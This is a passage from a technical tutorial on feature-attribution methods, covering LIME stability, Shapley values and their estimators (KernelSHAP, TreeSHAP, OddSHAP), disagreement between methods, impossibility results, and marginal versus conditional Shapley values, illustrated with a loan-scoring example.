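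More recent results are mixed. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested LIME on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and in six of them every rerun gave the same set of top features. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME to explain income predictions for 120 people, with 5,000 copies for each. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means an identical ranking, and the top three features usually stayed the same. LIME can therefore be stable enough for a short list of features, but users have to check this for their own model.

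Running LIME several times with different seeds and comparing the rankings shows how much they depend on the seed. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this with the average rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Five runs may be too few. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), using five runs made the features of one dataset look more clearly separated than they were, although the number of runs otherwise had little effect on the estimates.

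If the rankings disagree, LIME needs more copies, and Zhou and colleagues estimate how many. When LIME chooses between two candidate features, their method tests whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. If not, it multiplies the number of copies by (Z_α/Z_p)², where Z_α is the normal-distribution cutoff for the required significance level and Z_p is the cutoff for the level reached so far. With 1,000 copies, a p-value of 0.2 and a target of 0.05, the factor is (1.64/0.84)², so the next attempt needs about 3,800 copies. The method also needs an upper limit on the number of copies, because no number will distinguish two equally important features.

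A surrogate can have stable coefficients and still fit the model badly. In Patel's experiment, the surrogate typically accounted for only 55% of the weighted variation in the model's output, and for less than 50% in a fifth of explanations. The software reports this figure as R², which is worth checking before interpreting the coefficients.

### The Shapley value

LIME leaves the weighting of the groups to the user. Shapley's approach derives it from axioms.

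A *coalition* S is a set of features whose values count as known. The *value function* v(S) is the rule that says what the model's output is taken to be when only those features are known. The simplest rule keeps the input's values for the features in S and uses a baseline for the rest. With background data, one fills in the remaining features from each background row in turn and averages the outputs, which leads to marginal Shapley values. (Conditional Shapley values instead draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones.)

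With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket is what feature i adds to the coalition. The factor in front is the probability that, if all d features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when feature i arrives, over all possible orders.

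For f = x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), there are four coalitions:

- v(∅) = 0² × 0 = 0
- v({1}) = 2² × 0 = 0
- v({2}) = 0² × 3 = 0
- v({1, 2}) = 2² × 3 = 12

Both factors are ½. Feature 1 adds 0 to the empty coalition and 12 to {2}, so φ₁ = ½ × 0 + ½ × 12 = 6. The same calculation gives φ₂ = 6.

In the loan example, the Shapley values on the probability scale are −21 points for income and −34 for missed payments. They add up to the true gap of −55 because each is the average of the feature's effect when the other feature is at its typical value and its effect when the other feature is at hers.

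This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which closely resemble ones that Integrated Gradients satisfies. *Efficiency* is the same as completeness, and *linearity* here applies to weighted sums of value functions. *Symmetry* requires equal attributions for two features that add the same amount to every coalition, and *dummy* requires zero attribution for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition.

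Sarpong and Commey outline why no other formula satisfies all four axioms. If a value function equals 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives nothing to features outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency require the members to share the 1 equally. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these group functions, so linearity determines its attributions. The example above is 12 times the function for {1, 2}, so the answer has to be (6, 6). The penalty for a default or a bankruptcy is −2 times the function for each record alone plus 2 times the function for the pair, so each record gets −2 + 1 = −1, whereas occlusion gave both records zero.

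Integrated Gradients gives (8, 4) for the same function and baseline. The two methods differ because the Shapley formula uses only the four outputs listed above, while Integrated Gradients also uses the slopes between the baseline and the input, where x₁ has the steeper effect because it is squared. The function 2x₁x₂ has the same four outputs, and for it both methods give (6, 6).

So does 3x₁ + 2x₂, in which the features act separately. A Shapley value therefore doesn't show whether a feature contributed alone or only in combination. *Interaction indices* also assign numbers to groups of features. For x₁² × x₂, the pair gets the full 12. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) estimates such indices for inputs with up to thousands of features.

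### Why exact computation takes 2^d coalitions

Each feature is either in a coalition or not, so d features form 2^d coalitions. The formula gives each coalition's output a nonzero weight, so changing any one output would change the attributions. Without knowledge of the model's structure, an exact computation can't skip any coalition.

Four features require evaluating 16 coalitions, 20 require about a million, and 30 require 1.07 billion. At a millisecond per evaluation, 30 features take 12 days for one prediction, or about 20 months when averaging over 50 background rows. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. Beyond that, one can sample coalitions or use the structure of the model.

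### Permutation sampling

The simplest sampling method follows the random-order description. It starts at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one by one in a random order, and credits each feature with the change it causes in the model's output. It repeats this for many orders and averages the results.

In the two-feature example, a single order gives attributions of either (0, 12) or (12, 0). After 100 independent orders, the estimate for each feature has a standard error of 0.6, and halving that takes four times as many orders. The attributions from every order add up to exactly 12, so checking completeness cannot detect this sampling error, although it does detect numerical error in Integrated Gradients.

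Pairing each order with its reverse helps a great deal. Here one pair gives (6, 6) immediately.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, from the 2017 SHAP paper, fits a linear surrogate to coalitions, as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The weight of a coalition with s of the d features is

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for coalitions of one or three features and 0.125 for those of two. The surrogate must match the empty and the full coalition exactly.

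In the two-feature example, the second condition requires φ₁ + φ₂ = 12. The other two coalitions both have value 0 and weight ½, so the fit minimises ½φ₁² + ½φ₂², and the solution is (6, 6). *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) traces the general proof to a paper from 1988.

The proof applies to a fit to all 2^d coalitions, but in practice KernelSHAP samples a few thousand. Patel used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, so each explanation took up to 60,000 model evaluations and about 2.5 seconds. Patel also changed an easily overlooked default in the SHAP library, which selects features during the fit and can return exact zeros for features that have a small effect.

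Pairing works here too, with each sampled coalition evaluated alongside its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that this helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S), and pairing separates these from the sums v(S) + v(complement of S), which don't affect Shapley values. If no more than two features interact at a time, paired KernelSHAP is exact once it has enough samples for the fit.

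*Shapley Values* (2025) compared the paired versions of permutation sampling and KernelSHAP on a model with ten features. Permutation sampling was more accurate per draw, but each draw took 20 model evaluations, compared with two for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP was the better choice when evaluations took up most of the computing time.

A variant called LeverageSHAP draws every coalition size equally often. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that the number of samples sufficient for the estimates to reach their long-run accuracy grows like d(log d)² for LeverageSHAP and d(log d)⁴ for KernelSHAP. Both grow far more slowly than 2^d, but these results leave out constant factors, so they don't directly give a sample size.

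### An exact algorithm for trees

Decision trees allow a shortcut because each coalition leads to exactly one leaf. For example, a small tree might predict 0.8 for people with incomes of at least $30,000. For people with lower incomes, it predicts 0.2 if they have missed two or more payments and 0.6 otherwise. The loan applicant has an income below $30,000 and three missed payments, so her prediction is 0.2. The typical applicant's prediction is 0.8.

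For the tree to end up at a given leaf, certain features (*a* of them) must have her values, and certain others (*b* of them) must have the typical applicant's values. From that leaf, each of the *a* features gets the leaf's prediction times (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!, and each of the *b* features gets minus the prediction times *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!.

| Leaf | Prediction | Income | Missed payments | Credit to income | Credit to missed payments |
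|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, two or more missed | 0.2 | hers | hers | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Low income, fewer missed | 0.6 | hers | typical | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Higher income | 0.8 | typical | either | −0.8 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The totals are the exact Shapley values, and they sum to 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The calculation takes one pass over the leaves instead of a search through coalitions. Because Shapley values are linear, one can add up or average the results over many trees and many background rows. Thies and colleagues generalise this leaf-by-leaf calculation to interactions.

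TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm of this kind, takes time proportional to T × L × D² for T trees, each with L leaves and depth D, according to Sarpong and Commey. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, that is around 2.3 million steps, regardless of the number of features. It is the obvious choice for tree ensembles, but its two modes handle removed features differently and can give different attributions when features are correlated.

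### Accuracy and cost of current estimators

For other models, the most accurate recent estimators also use the tree algorithm. They train a set of trees to predict v(S) from the coalition, then compute the trees' Shapley values exactly. Because the trees' predictions are imperfect, RegressionMSR also estimates the Shapley values of the remaining error and adds them. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) reports an average error of 0.000135 over eight datasets for this approach, compared with 0.000876 for KernelSHAP. The error fell by a factor of 90 on census income data but hardly changed on house prices.

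Another approach adds interactions to KernelSHAP's linear surrogate. *PolySHAP* (2026) found that including larger interactions improves accuracy, but the fit needs at least as many samples as terms, and 100 features already form 4,950 pairs. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses trees to select important interactions and includes only those with an odd number of features, since the even ones cancel out.

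Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators at about 100 coalitions per feature. The table shows the mean squared error of four of them on a text classifier, an image classifier and two tabular models. Errors are comparable only within a column, because the models' outputs have different scales. The average rank covers all eight test models.

| Estimator | Text (14 features) | Image (16) | Cancer data (30) | Health survey (79) | Average rank |
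|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 1.50 |

On the health survey, OddSHAP's squared error is 60 times smaller than that of permutation sampling. Because permutation sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions evaluated, it would need around 350,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP's accuracy with 5,864. Even 5,864 coalitions require a lot of computation, because each was evaluated on 50 background rows, for a total of about 290,000 model evaluations.

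No estimator was the most accurate in every test. RegressionMSR was slightly better on the text and image classifiers. A method that assumes no interactions among five or more features had the lowest error on the cancer data, 0.00000064, but it did worse than permutation sampling on both neural networks, where such interactions are common. OddSHAP's own computation grows with the cube of the number of coalitions, and with fewer than ten coalitions per feature it just returns the Shapley values of the trees.

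With up to about 15 features and a fast model, evaluating every coalition is simpler than using any of these estimators. For larger inputs, LeverageSHAP is simpler to run than the tree-based estimators, and it had a lower error than permutation sampling on all eight test models. OddSHAP had a lower error than LeverageSHAP on all eight, by a factor ranging from under 2 to several hundred. Its added complexity is worthwhile when each evaluation is slow or the attributions have to be precise.

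### Amortised estimation

All these estimators start afresh for each prediction. A payment company that screens transactions in milliseconds can't wait seconds for each explanation. *Amortised* estimators move most of the computation to a training phase. One such estimator trains a neural network to return all of an input's attributions at once, by minimising KernelSHAP's weighted error averaged over many inputs. Each explanation then takes a single pass through the network.

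*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five datasets, including real payment fraud. With an all-zeros baseline, the one for which it did best, the network found on average 91% of the five features that a long KernelSHAP run ranked highest, and it agreed on the top feature 90% of the time. That is probably good enough for an analyst who wants a quick indication, but one error in ten on the top feature is too many for a letter that tells someone the main reason for a refusal.

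Repeating the run doesn't reveal such errors, because a trained network gives the same output every time. Measuring them requires computing accurate Shapley values for a sample of cases and comparing the network's output with them.

### Telling sampling error from a real difference

Suppose an estimate gives income an attribution of −0.30 and debt −0.25, or an attribution changes from 0.10 to 0.12 after a model update. Whether either difference is meaningful depends on how much the estimates vary when repeated on the same model and input.

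Sampling noise can be measured directly by explaining the same input with the same model under several random seeds and looking at the spread of the attributions. For comparing two features, the relevant spread is that of the difference between their attributions, calculated within each run. In the two-feature example, permutation sampling produces equal and opposite errors in the attributions of x₁ and x₂. After 100 sampled orders, each attribution therefore has a standard error of 0.6, but their difference has a standard error of 1.2. The gap in a result of (6.6, 5.4) is only one standard error, too small to rank the features.

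Patel applied this kind of control when replacing people's ages with the midpoints of broad age ranges, in six versions, without retraining the model. KernelSHAP's attribution for age moved by 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between reruns, so the effect was clearly real. LIME's attribution moved by more than its rerun noise in only two of the six versions, but without the reruns, all six results would have looked like effects of the age ranges.

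Patel used the same seeds before and after the change, which cancels much of the noise and is good practice for any such comparison. The smaller LIME effects may therefore be real, but someone comparing two single runs with different seeds could not have distinguished them from noise.

Rerunning an attribution method on the same model can also rule out noise as the main reason attributions differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined why accurate models trained on the same data get different attributions. The variance was 0.007 between KernelSHAP reruns on one model and 0.145 between models, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the models.

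*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) estimates the variance of each Shapley value from a single run, for cases where repeated runs would take too much computation. It does this by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the coalitions already evaluated.

Reruns show only the error that varies with the seed. If every run uses the same 40 background rows, the results can agree closely but still differ from those another 40 rows would give, so some reruns should draw new rows. An estimator that relies on trees without correcting for their remaining error can converge to the wrong values no matter how many coalitions it samples. Checking completeness detects neither problem. In Patel's 3,240 KernelSHAP explanations, the totals were correct to 15 decimal places because the method forces them to be.

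## Which questions an attribution can answer

Attribution methods can still disagree after sampling error is removed. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They worried when two methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

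Krishna and colleagues turned these worries into six measures of agreement and applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images. They used enough samples that adding more would have changed little. One of the models was a neural network that uses seven features to predict whether a defendant gets a high or a low score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these features were negatively correlated for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when both scored whole patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

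In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time, often because they trusted a method's theory or because its output matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues had picked examples with strong disagreement, so the study doesn't measure how common disagreement is. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to resolve them. The paper's headline figure of 86% is these 12 people out of the 14.

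*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) also reports considerable disagreement between four methods, on models that summarise news. LIME agreed least with the others. On Krishna and colleagues' news classifier, however, LIME agreed with the other methods more than KernelSHAP did, so the outlier is not always the same method.

### Why correct methods disagree

Here is what five methods give for f = x₁² × x₂ at (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0) where the method needs one:

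| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12 | 4 | Rate of change of the output at this input |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 12 | Straight-line estimate of the loss if the feature went to 0 |
| Occlusion | 12 | 12 | Actual loss if only this feature went to 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 4 | Share of the rise from 0 to 12 along a straight line |
| Shapley value | 6 | 6 | Share of the same rise, averaged over the orders in which features arrive |

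All of these numbers are correct. The methods can even rank the inputs in opposite orders and both be right. At (6, 2), the gradient is (24, 36), while Integrated Gradients gives (48, 24). A small increase in x₂ raises the output faster than the same increase in x₁, but x₁ accounts for more of the rise from the baseline.

Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data support this reading. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed strongly with each other, and so did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which measure contribution. Each sensitivity method disagreed with each contribution method.

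In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) reproduce the disagreement on the COMPAS data and attribute most of it to the choice of baseline. One of their simulated outcomes includes the sum X₁ + X₂, where X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. For an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, a zero baseline gives these features attributions of 1 and 2, but a baseline at the averages gives 1 and 0. Changing only the baseline therefore makes the more important feature appear irrelevant.

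They also compared attributions with the known effects in simulated data, using a correlation that ignores differences in offset and scale. When they standardised the features, most methods other than plain gradients tracked linear effects closely, and the methods with a chosen baseline or background also tracked nonlinear effects closely. But their simulated features had no correlations or interactions, and (8, 4) and (6, 6) in the table differ because of an interaction. Baselines therefore explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it on real data.

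### What a contribution reveals about sensitivity

People often compute a contribution when they want a sensitivity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the overall survival result.

In the loan example, the applicant's income contributed −1.0, yet earning more would raise her score. Because the model is linear in income, the user can find the correct slope, +0.05 per $1,000, by dividing −1.0 by the $20,000 shortfall that produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no correction of this kind is guaranteed to work for flexible models.

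Their theorem covers attributions that are linear and also complete relative to the average output over the background data. Here, *linear* means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution its function would get alone. This is a narrower meaning than in the earlier axioms. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output behaves while feature j stays within a distance δ of its actual value, and has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling. A *test* is any rule that looks only at the attributions and picks a candidate, possibly with the help of a coin. Let p₁ be the test's probability of being right for the least favourable model with the first behaviour, and p₂ the same for the second behaviour. Then, for every complete and linear method and every test,

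p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, with 0.5 for each, so no test based on such an attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem requires that some of the background data have values of feature j outside the δ-range. It also requires that the class of possible models include functions that follow either candidate inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

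Bilodeau and colleagues' result limits what a user can infer from an attribution that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but that is a different claim, and Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties.

### How the proof works

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but get the same attribution. Suppose a score depends only on income, the applicant earns $20,000, and half the background rows have an income of $20,000 and half $60,000. Models A and B both give her a score of 1. Between $10,000 and $30,000, A's score rises by 0.05 per $1,000 and B's falls at the same rate, so they reach 1.5 and 0.5 at $30,000. Each then changes linearly to a score of 1 at $60,000.

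Both models now average 1 over the background data, so by completeness income gets an attribution of 1 − 1 = 0 in each. An applicant who sees this 0 can't tell whether a higher income would help or hurt her.

The shared attribution could be any other number. If both lines instead reach −9 at $60,000, the background average is −4 and income gets +5 in both models. With more features, the general proof changes the model outside the δ-range in the same way, and linearity keeps the other features from affecting the result.

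Comparing methods would not help this applicant, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on both models. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement across methods as especially informative. However, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods that agree closely can still be "jointly wrong".

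Even for a simple function, an attribution can have the opposite sign from the slope. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with background data that have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The prediction is 0 and the average output is 0.75, so x gets an attribution of −0.75. But the slope, 2x − 1, is +1. Someone who reduced x slightly because of its negative attribution, hoping to raise the output, would lower the output instead.

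More generally, for f(x) = ax² − x the attribution is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 4, the slope is positive but the attribution is negative. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31% of the time.

This family is too small for the theorem to apply, and a user who knows that the model belongs to it can use the attribution's value as well as its sign. An attribution of −0.75 implies a = 1, which gives the correct slope of +1. The 31% error rate applies only to users who rely on the sign alone.

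### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions are more reliable for networks trained on real data than for those in the proof. They trained 10 networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test examples per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction to see whether increases gave a higher average output than decreases, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then measured how well each method's attributions predicted these two results.

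SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, which makes sense because both questions are about small changes. On the image datasets, no method did much better than guessing.

The evidence on direction is weaker than it looks because the test compares the attribution with a threshold without using the feature's own value. In a linear model, a feature with a positive slope gets a negative SHAP value whenever its value is below its background average. SHAP would therefore often fail this test even though the model's slopes can be recovered exactly from its values. This may also be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its mean, since the difference between a feature's value and its minimum is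 never negative.

The test resembles how people use attributions, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that relies on signs and sizes in this way. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on them this way, but they are less informative about users who take the baseline into account.

### Running the model on changed inputs

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about particular changes by making the changes and running the model again. If the loan applicant asks what a higher income would do, the lender can run the original model four times, with incomes of $25,000, $30,000, $35,000 and $40,000, without using attribution. Her predicted chance of repayment rises from 27% to 32%, 38%, 44% and 50%, so $40,000 would be enough for approval.

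Showing that a feature has no effect nearby is harder, because the model's output might change between the points tested. Ruling this out requires assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose a 1% change in a feature moves the output by at most 1%, and we want to detect any effect of 1% or more as the feature rises by up to 5%. Running the model with increases of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% is enough, because an effect that large cannot appear and disappear between neighbouring points.

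Varying many features together takes far more runs. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 random runs would have a more than 90% chance of detecting such an effect. That would be too few if the effect occurs only when all ten pixels are near the top of their range, because random runs produce such inputs about a thousand times less often than they assume. Changed inputs can also be off-manifold, meaning unlike real data.

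### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns whether a test is guaranteed to work for every model in a rich class. A test without that guarantee can still work for most models that people train. The experiments suggest that the common tests often fail on trained networks too, but these experiments covered only small networks and two tasks.

The theorem does not cover some questions. For a linear model, a reader can work out the slope from the attribution unless the feature equals its background average, as the applicant's debt did. The gradient, which is not complete, reliably answers questions about small enough changes. The proof also covers only marginal Shapley values, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional ones.

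Users may also have more information than a single list of attributions. A lender can train a model under the constraint that the score never falls as income rises, which rules out model B. Attributions for two incomes also help an applicant. Under model A, income gets +0.25 at $25,000 and 0 at $20,000, which shows that the score rises between those incomes. But the applicant could learn the same thing with less computation by comparing the two scores.

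The attribution of 0 was correct for a different question, namely how much the applicant's income accounts for the gap between her score and the background average. Her score equals that average, so her income accounts for none of the gap.

### The logical objection to SHAP

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva object to SHAP because its scores can conflict with the logic of a decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Under the definition in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024), a feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any member were removed, and *irrelevant* otherwise.

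Suppose a lender approves a loan (output 1) only if the applicant passes both an income check, x₁, and an identity check, x₂. This applicant fails the income check and passes the identity check. The failed check guarantees refusal on its own, so income is relevant and identity is irrelevant. If all four combinations of results are equally common, the value function is

- v(∅) = ¼
- v({1}) = 0
- v({2}) = ½
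- v({1, 2}) = 0

The Shapley values are −3/8 for income and +1/8 for identity, so an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. Suppose the output is x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees this output, but fixing either alone does not, so x₁ is relevant. Its Shapley value is 0 because learning x₁ raises the expected output by ¼ if only x₂ is known, lowers it by ¼ if only x₃ is known, and has no effect if neither or both are known.

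*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with each fault exist for any number of variables, three or more. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the whole concept is "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the formula counts coalitions it should exclude.

The main proposed repair keeps Shapley's formula and changes the value function. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), a feature gets credit when fixing it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. If v(S) is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, the scores are (1, 0) for the lender with two checks and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) for the model that chooses between records. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* formally requires that a feature score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and calls for scores that work when predictions are categories instead of numbers.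 For regression models, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) counts a set as sufficient if it keeps the output similar to the original.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), from the same line of criticism, addresses two possible replies: that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and that the counterexamples are small, artificial classifiers. It responds to the second that there are already a vast number of counterexamples. These are a good reason not to treat a Shapley value of zero as proof that a feature is irrelevant, but they don't show how often the faults are serious in trained models.

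A defender of SHAP can also deny that the +1/8 is a fault. For someone whose income result is still unknown, passing the identity check raises the chance of approval from ¼ to ½, and a Shapley value averages effects of this kind. It therefore measures contribution, while the critics want a measure of sufficiency. Unlike Shapley values, the repaired scores can never be negative, because fixing more features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. As a result, they don't show that one check counted against the applicant and the other in her favour. They also depend on every possible combination of values, including combinations that never occur in real data.

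The objection is therefore valid against using SHAP to decide which facts were enough for a refusal, but it does not show that SHAP measures contributions incorrectly.

### Choosing a method for a question

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How does the output respond to a tiny change in this feature? | Gradient, or SmoothGrad if the map is too speckled; for decision trees, rerunning the model with small changes |
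| What would the prediction be if this feature had a certain other value? | Running the model with that value |
| How much of the gap from a reference prediction does this feature account for? | Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for neural networks, TreeSHAP for trees, sampled Shapley values for other models |
| Did the features act separately or in combination? | Interaction indices |
| Which features were enough to guarantee the prediction? | A minimal sufficient set |
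| Which part of the image did the classifier respond to? | HiResCAM, or Grad-CAM for a rough look |
| Does the model use this feature at all? | Gradients over many inputs |
| Is the feature associated with the outcome in the world? | Analysis of the data, since attributions describe only the model |

Koenen and Wright recommend gradients for finding out whether a model uses a feature. They simulated data with 20 features, half of which affected the outcome. Gradients separated the two halves almost perfectly when the effects were linear or the features were categorical, but they estimated each feature's contribution poorly. Shapley-based methods did better when the effects were nonlinear and there was plenty of training data.

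Two methods are worth comparing only if they answer the same question, with the same baseline and on the same scale. Each also needs a few reruns, because noise can look like disagreement. If Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still differ after these checks, at least two features interact in the model, because both methods must give the same attributions for a model that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature.

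## Choosing how to treat correlated features

Two sets of Shapley values can measure different things even if they explain the same prediction with the same background data, because they can use different value functions. A value function gives an output when only some features are known, so it needs a way to fill in the missing values. When features are correlated, the analyst has to decide whether the known features should influence those replacement values. Independent features don't require this decision because the known ones carry no information about the rest, which leaves only one sensible way to fill in the missing values.

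### A feature the model never reads

Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₁ and x₂ both follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9. The input is (1, 1). Three of the four coalitions have straightforward values: v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1 and v({1, 2}) = 1.

The remaining one, v({2}), is the output when only x₂ is known. To compute it, marginal Shapley values draw x₁ from all the background data, where x₁ averages 0, while conditional Shapley values draw x₁ only from cases with x₂ = 1, where it averages 0.9.

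| Version | v({2}) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 | ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45 |

The conditional version gives almost half the credit to x₂, a feature the model never uses. This is consistent with Shapley's dummy axiom, which requires zero credit only for features that add nothing to any coalition. Here x₂ adds 0.9 to the empty coalition because it predicts x₁ well.

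At (0, 1) the output is 0, the same as the average, and the marginal values are (0, 0). The conditional values are (−0.45, 0.45), because knowing x₂ raises the expected output and then learning x₁ brings it back to 0.

Many papers, and the SHAP software, call the marginal version "interventional". Some call the conditional version "observational".

### The case for marginal values

To someone who wants to know what the model does, the 0.45 looks like an error, since changing x₂ would never change the output. Sundararajan and Najmi objected on this ground in 2019. They proposed a stricter dummy axiom that applies to the model instead of the value function and gives a feature zero if changing it never affects the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal values satisfy this axiom but conditional values do not.

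Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum gave a causal argument the same year, which Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) summarise in *Causal Shapley Values*. The argument separates a real-world quantity from the model input that records it. A higher income may lead people to borrow more, but typing a higher income into the lender's software does not change the debt field. The marginal value function therefore measures what an input does to the program by setting that input and letting the others vary as they normally would.

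Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, give a hypothetical court case in which this choice matters. A model predicts reoffending only from whether the person has reoffended before, and race is correlated with that record in the data. A convict who asks how the model reached its result should learn that it did not use race, and only the marginal Shapley values show this.

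Marginal values are also much easier to compute. They require only a set of background rows. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, they equal βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland argued in 2019 that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly dependent. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) give the main reason in their paper on *shapr*, a software package for conditional values. Computing marginal values means running the model on implausible combinations of features that were absent from its training data, and its output for them has little practical relevance. Frye and colleagues made the same objection. If no applicant could have a certain combination of income and debt, it is hard to see why the model's output for that combination should affect anyone's explanation.

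Conditional values can also reveal indirect use of a feature. A lender might drop a protected characteristic from its model but keep other features that predict it. The dropped characteristic's marginal value is then always zero, but its conditional value may not be. Chen and colleagues showed this with a linear model that predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it in the explanation, it received a nonzero conditional value because it is correlated with the features the model does use.

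This is a useful warning but weak evidence of bias, because a characteristic can get credit just for being correlated with a legitimate feature, as race was in the court example. Chen and colleagues also note that an ordinary correlation analysis can find such proxies.

### Running the model on impossible inputs

In the example above, marginal values pair x₁ = 1 with values of x₂ from the whole population. When x₁ is 1, 95% of x₂ values lie between about 0.05 and 1.75, but about 56% of the values drawn from the whole population fall outside that range.

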